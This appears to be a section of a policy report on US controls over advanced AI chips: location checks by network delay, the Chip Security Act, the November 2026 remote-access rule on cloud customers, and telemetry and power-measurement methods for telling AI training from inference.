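An error of 100 km matters in Seoul, which is about 50 km from North Korea, but not in Kuala Lumpur. The 100 km is also a median, so half of the estimates are worse. The outline calls for more landmarks near such borders and suggests adding authenticated satellite positioning, which would require the owner to install an antenna. Even an accuracy of 20 miles (32 km) isn't enough to tell neighbouring data centres apart, so chips could move undetected between two companies in the same city.

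It's less clear how well the method works on AI chips in the countries that matter most for smuggling. Researchers have tested a simple version on an H100. Europe and the US have dense, direct networks, but in a region with less developed ones, an internet provider may send domestic traffic through another country, which would make a chip that never moved look far away. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location technologies brittle and untested at scale. The criticism about scale is fair, and it would be a good reason to run trials in Southeast Asia before anyone imposes a penalty based on a delay.

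False alarms would be the main practical problem. If 1% of daily checks on 100,000 chips wrongly placed a chip abroad, officials would have 1,000 false alarms a day. Requiring three suspicious results in a row would reduce this to about one every ten days if the errors were independent, but often they won't be. For example, a damaged undersea cable would delay signals from every chip in a building until someone repaired the cable. The outline suggests comparing measurements over hours or days and asking the internet provider about unusual routes before starting an investigation.

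The cost is low by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the higher network estimate is $12.50 per chip per year.

### Chips that don't respond

Disconnecting a chip is simpler for a smuggler than faking a delay. Chips in a shipping container or a warehouse can't respond either, so the method can't detect a diversion on the way to the customer. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that a firmware update could locate chips NVIDIA has already exported, but owners of smuggled chips won't install an update that exposes them.

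A chip's failure to respond is still useful evidence if officials know which chips should be responding. For that, they need a register of each chip's owner and expected location, and rules for reporting when a chip breaks or changes hands. Even honest owners would have many changes to report. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American computing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, owners of 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year, and a smuggler could try to hide a few dozen missing chips among those replacements.

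To catch this, Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests. BIS would choose serial numbers from the register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The chance of catching a missing chip follows the same formula as the trials in a staged rollout, so the method is much better at catching large diversions than small ones. If 10% of an owner's chips are missing, 20 requests have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, that chance falls to 18%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 requests. The requests also take working chips out of service, though BIS could lend the owner replacements.

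### The Chip Security Act

Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's own policy, so the company can change it, and it doesn't cover chips from AMD or other makers. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require checks on every exported AI chip for data centres. A version of the bill has been before the House since May 2025. The most detailed recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

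The text requires a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips but leaves the choice of mechanism to Commerce. It could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company (or another that Commerce trusts) that keeps secure control of them;
- location checks by delay, using a trusted landmark server;
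- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill's "attestations" are company statements signed by a manager rather than by a chip. A US cloud company with data centres abroad could probably comply using these statements, without measuring any delays. Fleet Intelligence might qualify as a delay-based check if Commerce accepted NVIDIA's own servers as trusted landmarks. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

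| Time after the bill becomes law | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Commerce starts to assess possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | It reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | It publishes draft rules |
| One year | It issues final rules and requires a mechanism on exported chips |
| Two years, then annually for three years | It assesses whether the mechanisms need strengthening |
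| Up to two years after such an assessment | It may require stronger mechanisms |

The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it to or within a foreign country. It would apparently not cover chips already abroad until someone next transferred them.

Commerce would also gain the power to verify where a chip is and who owns it, to keep a register of exported chips with their locations and current users, and to demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. The register would be optional. Breaking the rules would violate the existing export-control law, which carries penalties.

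The final rules may, but need not, require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the rules had to include this reporting duty. Without it, a neocloud could learn that 200 of its chips had stopped responding and tell nobody until the next audit.

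Commerce could waive any of the requirements after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. It would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export powers hadn't solved the problem of foreign chips sold without such mechanisms. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

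The text also states that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely), a geofencing mechanism (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The bill does not apply to chips in the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, overstates the text when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause says only that the bill does not direct Commerce to require them, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

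### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). ZDNet Korea (2026) attributed the timing to the Super Micro indictment a week earlier, and called the bill light regulation because it does not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown.

That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's engineers may have disagreed. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who discussed the technical questions with NVIDIA, said in November that the company's representatives had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026),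 which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to questions about it.

Foster's account is the only one, and he has an interest in the bill. NVIDIA's later decision to require location checks from foreign neoclouds makes his account more believable, because the company probably would not require something it thought impossible. The association was right that nobody had tested the method on a large fleet, but its objection is weaker against a bill that also accepts audits and company statements, which are feasible and already in use.

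Other critics think the bill requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" in the clause on audits. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can bring chips back for the visit or remove evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, accepts that "periodic" doesn't have to mean regular. Commerce could solve the problem by writing random or short-notice visits into its rules, but the bill doesn't require it to.

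Rehman also points out that the main deadline has grown from 180 days in the May 2025 version to a year. In the slowest case, stronger mechanisms would become mandatory about four years after the bill passes, but Commerce could act before the deadlines.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the final defence package, along with two other bills on exports to China. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have done every year for half a century. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed little, but the final text was not yet public, so the reporting duty and the waiver could still differ from the June text.

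### Tracking, backdoors and kill switches

Foreign governments may see anti-smuggling tools as a means of spying. In 2025 China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA for questioning over concerns that the US government could use functions in the company's chips as a backdoor, a hidden way to track or shut them down. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors.

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that NVIDIA went further in August 2025 and said its chips should not have kill switches either. Such a feature would let someone disable an exported chip without the user's consent. The company summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

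The security argument for this position is good, because a kill switch carries the same risks as a universal stop command, including stolen keys and faulty orders. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to listen in, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. Only one commercial phone included it, and political support collapsed over the danger of deliberately weakening security. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason, because foreign buyers might prefer chips that the US government can't turn off.

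The comparison with the Clipper chip fits a kill switch much better than a delay measurement. A landmark server confirms that a chip with a certain key responded within a certain time. It doesn't receive the customer's data and can't instruct the chip. New software for communicating with landmarks could contain flaws, but an attacker who took over a landmark would gain far less than one who stole the key to a kill switch.

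Fleet Intelligence collects more than delay measurements, and it sends all its telemetry to a service run by an American company. When NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, it repeated that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology" and stressed that installing the software was optional. Both statements could have been true then. But a neocloud in Singapore that must now install the software to buy GPUs no longer has that choice, and it makes little practical difference that the tracking is done in software.

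### Knowing where a chip is, who uses it and how to stop it

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia installs and registers 1,000 GPUs, and every one responds within two milliseconds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. BIS can be confident that the GPUs are in or near Malaysia, but it still doesn't know whether the company renting them is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer working over the internet. Neither case involves smuggling. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) made the same point about NVIDIA's requirement. BIS could identify the renter only from the neocloud's customer records, which the US remote-access rule of November 2026 deals with.

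If the neocloud said it served many small customers but telemetry showed all 1,000 GPUs running at a constant rate for two months, an auditor would have reason to ask who was using them. The auditor would still be guessing about the kind of work, and the telemetry wouldn't identify the customer.

Suppose 200 of the GPUs stop responding in Malaysia and later respond from a location consistent with southern China. Fleet Intelligence can't switch them off, because its agent is read-only. BIS could open an investigation, seek penalties and refuse the company further export licences, and NVIDIA could refuse to sell it more GPUs, but none of these measures would stop the 200 GPUs from working.

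Some people want to build enforcement into the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests slowing or disabling a chip after it repeatedly fails location checks, but only once thorough tests have shown that the checks are accurate and secure. Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and someone would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Without such measures, enforcement depends on what the owner has to lose. A neocloud that needs NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs has a strong reason to keep its current ones where they are allowed to be, while a shell company set up to make a single purchase has almost none.

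## Checking who rents the chips: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

A GPU that passes daily checks confirming it is in Malaysia may still be rented by a company in Beijing. Until November 2026, BIS required a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to that company, but had told the cloud industry that renting out computing power was not an export. A new rule requires chip sellers and foreign data centres to find out who is renting large amounts of computing power. They need a licence if the customer or its parent company is based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

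### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

US export rules apply to commodities, software and technology. A customer who rents a GPU in Singapore sends it a program and gets back the results, while the GPU stays where it is. BIS therefore advised that a company selling computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The quotation is from *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis of the new rule by the law firm WilmerHale.

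In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement to advanced chips going to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not say whether this included renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. Smuggling into China probably accounted for part of that demand.

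BIS had also tried to learn more about cloud customers. In January 2024 it proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. That September it proposed that developers report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Both proposals relied at least partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and neither was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally repeals it.

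The US took two smaller steps earlier in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made checks on remote users a condition of licences for certain chips going to China itself. In May, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporting chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary required a licence. Neither settled how the rules applied when a Chinese company rented a chip owned by a Malaysian company.

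### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already comply, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale sees their authorship as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. "Super intelligence" in the announcement's title is the administration's new official term for AI.

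The table sets out the main licence requirement, which BIS placed in a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24.

| Element | What the rule covers |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology |
| Place | Data centres anywhere outside the United States |
| Customers | Companies with their own or their ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (China, Russia, Iran and 19 others) |
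| Amount | Access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", at one data centre or several linked ones |
| Uses | All AI work except commercial recommender systems |
| Who needs a licence | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the hardware, including a data-centre operator that starts using it for such customers |
| State of mind | The company knows of the use, or is aware that it is highly probable |

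TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. It is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this gives

$$989.5 \times 16 = 15{,}832.$$

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}.$$

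According to National Law Review, 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs or five racks of its GB200 system would also exceed the threshold. The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy per year without a licence. Meta's Llama 3 cluster was more than 21 times the threshold.

A customer's location doesn't determine whether it counts as Chinese. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company does count. A Singaporean company with a Chinese founder does not, unless someone in China owns or controls it.

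The licence requirement can also apply to chips that never move. A neocloud in Japan might buy 5,000 B200s for Japanese customers and a year later rent 400 of them to that Singapore subsidiary. The 400 GPUs total 14.4 million TPP, so the neocloud would need a licence before giving the subsidiary access. BIS treats such a change of use as a transfer of the hardware within the country. This holds even if the neocloud bought the GPUs from a local dealer and had no part in importing them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

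Data centres that were providing such customers with a "significant volume" of computing power before the rule appeared must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that applying by that date isn't enough. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a data centre could apply promptly and still have to suspend a customer while it waits for an answer. BIS didn't define "significant volume", although the term probably means the same 12 million TPP.

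The exception for recommender systems is the only part of the rule that depends entirely on the kind of work the chips do. It covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as those that choose the next video on a social network. These tools may not generate new content, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. To verify that a customer's software qualifies, a provider has to know what it does, because the same GPUs could run a language model.

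Separately, BIS now requires a licence for all shipments of advanced chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Licensing lets the government examine buyers in these countries before the chips arrive, instead of relying mainly on the seller as it does elsewhere.

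The rule's strangest omission is that it doesn't cover chips located in the United States. Under its terms, a Chinese company may still rent a chip in Virginia from an American cloud provider, because the chip has not left the country. The provider would need a licence to offer that company the same GPUs in Frankfurt. The January 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on foreign customers of US data centres, but the November rule contains no replacement for it.

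### What sellers and data centres have to find out

A know-your-customer check normally covers only the company that signs the contract. Under the new rule, a chip seller also has to learn about that company's customers. If NVIDIA sells GPUs to a neocloud in Norway, it must obtain enough information about the neocloud's checks on its customers to show BIS that it had no reason to expect a prohibited use. The neocloud has to establish whether anyone in China, Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included indirect control so that companies couldn't avoid the rule by spinning off a business.

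If the neocloud refuses to answer, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy, BIS presumes that NVIDIA knows of a prohibited use unless NVIDIA resolves the doubt before the sale. This removes any temptation for sellers to avoid asking.

BIS also wants to know about customers from unrestricted countries that train, help to train or provide a model for a Chinese company. A French developer that rents GPUs in Norway and sells access to its chatbot in China might therefore bring the Norwegian data centre under the rule. To find out, the data centre would have to ask the developer who the developer's own customers are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that many contracts will need new clauses before anyone can demand an answer.

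Suppliers must keep records of the information they collect, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). When a sale needs no licence, they must also warn the buyer that it would have to get one before renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). This notice makes it hard for a neocloud to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

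The rule is less clear about how to add up the computing power. If eight small companies with Chinese parents each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, they would exceed the threshold together, but each would be far below it alone. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that all restricted companies receive, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether separate customers count together. If they do, a data centre has to check the ownership of its small customers as well as its large ones.

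BIS counts data centres together if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them, even when the link is only digital, so spreading GPUs over several linked buildings doesn't lower the count. Many cloud providers run their regions roughly this way. Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider keeping the capacity for restricted customers separate, which would at least make it easier to measure.

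Ordinary export rules also exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts. BIS left this exemption out of the remote-access rule, so a Taiwanese server with an NVIDIA GPU in it is still covered.

### BIS's older 50% test

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now says that chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company was the main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of the centre's total computing power. NVIDIA reportedly applies a similar limit, refusing to supply buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

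The 50% test and the 12 million TPP threshold catch different data centres:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | More than 50%? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,900 | No | Yes, by a factor of 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes | No |

NVIDIA's reported limit would have allowed the first data centre to rent a Chinese developer enough GPUs for a serious training run. A customer's share of a data centre has little to do with what the customer can train, so the new threshold is the better test. NVIDIA's limit is useful mainly against small data centres built for a single Chinese customer.

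BIS advises companies to report themselves if they have violated the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it. A neocloud that relied on the earlier advice about cloud computing has good reason to feel misled. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed unnoticed since 2023.

### Whether BIS needed a new law

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubts that those powers include requiring a license when one foreign company sells a computing service to another. BIS seems to have had the same doubt, since it had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. That bill would let Commerce control remote access to chips through cloud services as it controls exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it will lapse unless it passes before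 this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The doubt is smaller for new chips on their way to a data centre, because BIS has long required licences for goods when the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose. It is greater for chips that are already abroad and stay in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. An operator that challenged the rule in court would probably raise this first.

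A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, may settle the question sooner. It would stop US companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Provisions backed by Senator Dave McCormick would also prevent Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to Eastland, the bill is one of two others in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act. How far it would support the November rule depends on the final text. A law would at least last longer than an interim rule, which the next administration could repeal as easily as this one repealed its predecessor's.

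### Four jobs for a cloud provider

The November rule uses only part of what a cloud provider could do. Heim and colleagues, in their 2024 account, gave providers four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | What the November rule asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects its hardware and its customers' models against theft | Nothing in the customer checks |
| Record keeper | Records who its customers are and how much computing they use, and gives the records to the government when the law requires it | Records of ownership checks, which the chip seller must be able to show BIS |
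| Verifier | Checks whether what customers declare is true | Checks on ownership, and on what recommender systems do |
| Enforcer | Limits or refuses service to customers who break the rules | No access above the threshold without a licence |

A provider needs different amounts of information for each role. It can keep good records using only its contracts, invoices and scheduler logs. Verifying what a customer says about a model may require measurements from inside the machines, or the customer's help. Enforcement is technically the easiest, but the provider has to know which customer to cut off, and it loses that customer's business.

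Chip-hours are probably the most informative record that a provider already has, because a regulator can convert them into FLOP, as it could with the GPU-hours in Meta's logs. An H100 can in theory do almost 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other GPUs. A reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the size in the September 2024 proposal, then takes

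$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours}.$$

On 100,000 chips, that is about 694 hours, or 29 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be almost $140 million, which no provider would overlook.

The estimate depends on the assumed speed. If a customer's chips could run at their theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers, the run would need only 28 million chip-hours, and 8-bit arithmetic could halve that. A provider that had to report every run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore start asking questions well before a customer reached 69 million chip-hours. A customer could also split a run across several providers so that none of them saw the total.

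The November threshold limits the speed of computing, not the total amount, and it is very low for a run of this size. A customer that rented 757 H100s, the most the rule allows without a licence, would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But a useful model can take far less computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with slower links between chips but the same TPP. DeepSeek's cluster was therefore about 2.7 times the threshold, although a limit based on 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would not have covered its training run.

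Because the threshold is low, the rule also covers many ordinary customers. At the same assumed price, renting 758 H100s costs about $1.1 million a month, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

### How Microsoft cut off a military customer

Cloud providers rarely explain how they investigate and cut off a large customer, but Microsoft did in 2025. That August, the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

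Microsoft hired an outside law firm and began a review. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They had not looked at the customer's content, because Microsoft had promised to keep it private. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, showing that Israel's Ministry of Defense had been using storage in the Netherlands and some of Microsoft's AI services.

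Microsoft could tell from the records how much the customer stored, where, and which services it paid for, but not what was in the files. It had to combine the records with what journalists had learned from people inside the unit. Without the newspaper reports, it might not have acted. An earlier review, in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, and the company had admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

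Microsoft disabled only some of the ministry's subscriptions, along with the storage and AI services that came with them. It continued other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. This was more precise than closing an account, though Microsoft still had to choose which subscriptions to disable without reading the data in them.

The *Guardian* reported that the unit had taken the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Its sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision ended its own involvement but probably not the surveillance.

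An AI developer facing a cut-off could save its work even more quickly. The checkpoint of a model with 400 billion weights might take up about 6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in 80 minutes. Storage is easy to buy, but the developer would struggle to continue training elsewhere, because few companies have tens of thousands of spare accelerators linked by a fast network. A cut-off should therefore delay a large training run longer than it delayed Unit 8200, as long as other providers don't accept the same customer. Microsoft acted under its own terms of service, which didn't bind Amazon, whereas the November rule binds every foreign data centre that uses covered American chips. A Chinese developer that lost one provider would therefore need a licence at the next.

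### Objections to the checks

Shell companies are the obvious way around an ownership check. A Chinese developer could set up a company in Singapore with a local owner and a private agreement about who really controls it, and the company's documents might all be genuine. How easily a provider could spot the shell depends on the size of the rental. A company that spends $140 million on GPUs but has no products, staff or visible investors should make any provider suspicious, and the provider can also see who pays the bills and where people log in from. A shell that rents 700 H100s for $1 million a month looks much more like a normal start-up. It is also below the threshold, so three such shells at three unrelated providers could rent slightly more GPUs than DeepSeek used for V3, though the developer would still have to make the three clusters work together.

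Providers also have a financial reason to accept plausible documents. The presumption of knowledge partly offsets this, because the chip seller risks its own penalty if it accepts poor answers. But the seller also earns money from the sale, so neither party is independent. BIS could ask for outside audits of the largest neoclouds' customer checks, as bank regulators do for money-laundering checks.

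The ownership checks require names, contracts and payment records, but they don't require the provider to read prompts, code or model weights, so a customer can use confidential computing and still pass. The checks put the data centres' commercial secrets at greater risk than customers' privacy. A neocloud that gives NVIDIA its customer list is giving it to a supplier that also invests in its competitors. The rule requires "sufficient information" about the checks, so a summary or an auditor's certificate might be enough, but BIS would have to say so.

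The cost is hard to estimate because so much of the rule is still undefined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be onerous and lists work that includes measuring aggregate TPP for every customer, tracing ownership, and amending contracts with customers and with those customers' own customers. Large cloud companies have lawyers and software for this, but a small neocloud may refuse all Chinese customers, including those the rule allows. BIS could reduce the burden without much loss by defining its terms and publishing a standard questionnaire. Raising the threshold would also save money, but DeepSeek's V3 is a good reason not to raise it far.

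Foreign governments may object more to the principle than to the paperwork. A data centre in Thailand that rents GPUs to a Chinese company now needs permission from Washington, even if the rental is legal in both Thailand and China. BIS has also warned that it may impose import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse export status on countries that tolerate evasion. Buyers who dislike this have a reason to look for chips from elsewhere, and the rule no longer covers those who switch. The rule's defenders can reply that it is narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also stresses that the rule doesn't ban American chips in allied countries. These points will probably satisfy Norway more than Malaysia, where each shipment also needs a licence unless the recipient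 is American.

The rule has little force against providers that don't need anything more from the United States. It doesn't cover a data centre in China that uses Chinese chips. An operator using smuggled NVIDIA chips is already breaking the law and won't check who owns its customers. The rule does cover a foreign neocloud that bought its GPUs lawfully, but BIS can't enter the company's building or close its customers' accounts. BIS can fine the company, which may have no assets in the United States, or block its future purchases.

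## Telling training from inference: telemetry and power-measurement experiments

The November rule applies mostly regardless of what kind of AI work the chips are doing. A rule about large training runs would depend on knowing this, because the same GPUs can train a model one week and answer users' questions the next. Workload classification tries to tell which they are doing from measurements such as power draw, without reading the customer's code or data.

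Much of this work goes back to Shavit's (2023) proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* At random moments, a chip's firmware would save a copy of the model weights held in its memory and record a fingerprint of them. The developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training produced the saved weights. This could reveal a lot about a run, including its size and the type of data. But Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing exempt work such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to run without the logging firmware, and inspectors would have no record of what they did.

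A year later, Heim and colleagues thought cloud providers could probably tell training from inference using data they already collected, though they listed evasion as an open problem. Three studies from 2026 tested how well this works, using measurements from inside the chip, from its power cables and from a simulated data centre.

### Why training leaves a different trace

In inference, a model makes only a forward pass, in which its layers process the input one after another and produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, and then an update to the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so processing the same text takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference.

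A power meter can't directly distinguish training from inference. Training a model on some text takes about as much energy as using a finished model to process three times as much text, and the meter doesn't record the amount of text. Comparing the amount of arithmetic with memory traffic isn't reliable either. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 non-training settings on an H100, and 101 looked like training by that measure.

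The pattern over time is more informative. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the weight update is the clearest sign of training on a single GPU. The cores are heavily used during the forward and backward passes, but during the update the GPU spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

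During training, the GPUs in a large cluster calculate together, then wait while they exchange results, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses figures from earlier research in which calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle and power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. Inference usually has no such regular pattern, because requests arrive at irregular times and the server keeps changing which ones it processes together.

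### Measurements on single GPUs

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have built-in counters that software can read without slowing the job down. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the cores and the memory are, and the data flowing into and out of the GPU. A more detailed profiling tool would have made the jobs take at least 13 times as long.

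Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers disguised what the GPU was doing. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and used these to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many decision trees. On runs that weren't used to build it, the classifier correctly separated training from everything else in 98.2% of windows.

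The classifier also worked well on GPU models that were missing from its training data, as long as that data covered several other models. This would save a regulator from rebuilding it for every new chip. But a classifier trained on one consumer graphics card was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs.

None of these jobs used more than eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Some were also easy to classify, such as the 34 recordings of idle GPUs. The collection didn't include a service that answers many users at once, although this is probably one of the most common kinds of inference in a commercial cloud.

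Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the chip, clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and taking 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion weights each and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though it was tested on language models left out of its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

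Such a fast probe may not be necessary. With only about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still about 95%.

In all the inference recordings, however, the GPU only processed prompts in bulk and never generated replies one token at a time, which is what a chatbot does. Processing prompts keeps the cores busy, much as training does, so generating replies would probably be easier to tell from training, but this should be tested. Each training recording contained at least one complete weight update. A larger training run might go more than five seconds between updates, in which case the auditor would need longer recordings.

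### Measurements on a whole building

Metering a building's power supply would take far less equipment than putting a probe on every GPU. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach in simulation because they had no power data from a real facility. In their simulated data centre, 90% of the AI power goes to one main job, and the rest goes to four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt finished models. The detector has to classify the main job as training or inference.

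The training simulation comes from earlier research on how AI affects electricity grids, which drew on published measurements. The team wrote the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real power traces.

The rhythm of a training run is rarely perfectly steady, because an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow every step. The detector therefore has to follow a frequency that drifts. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

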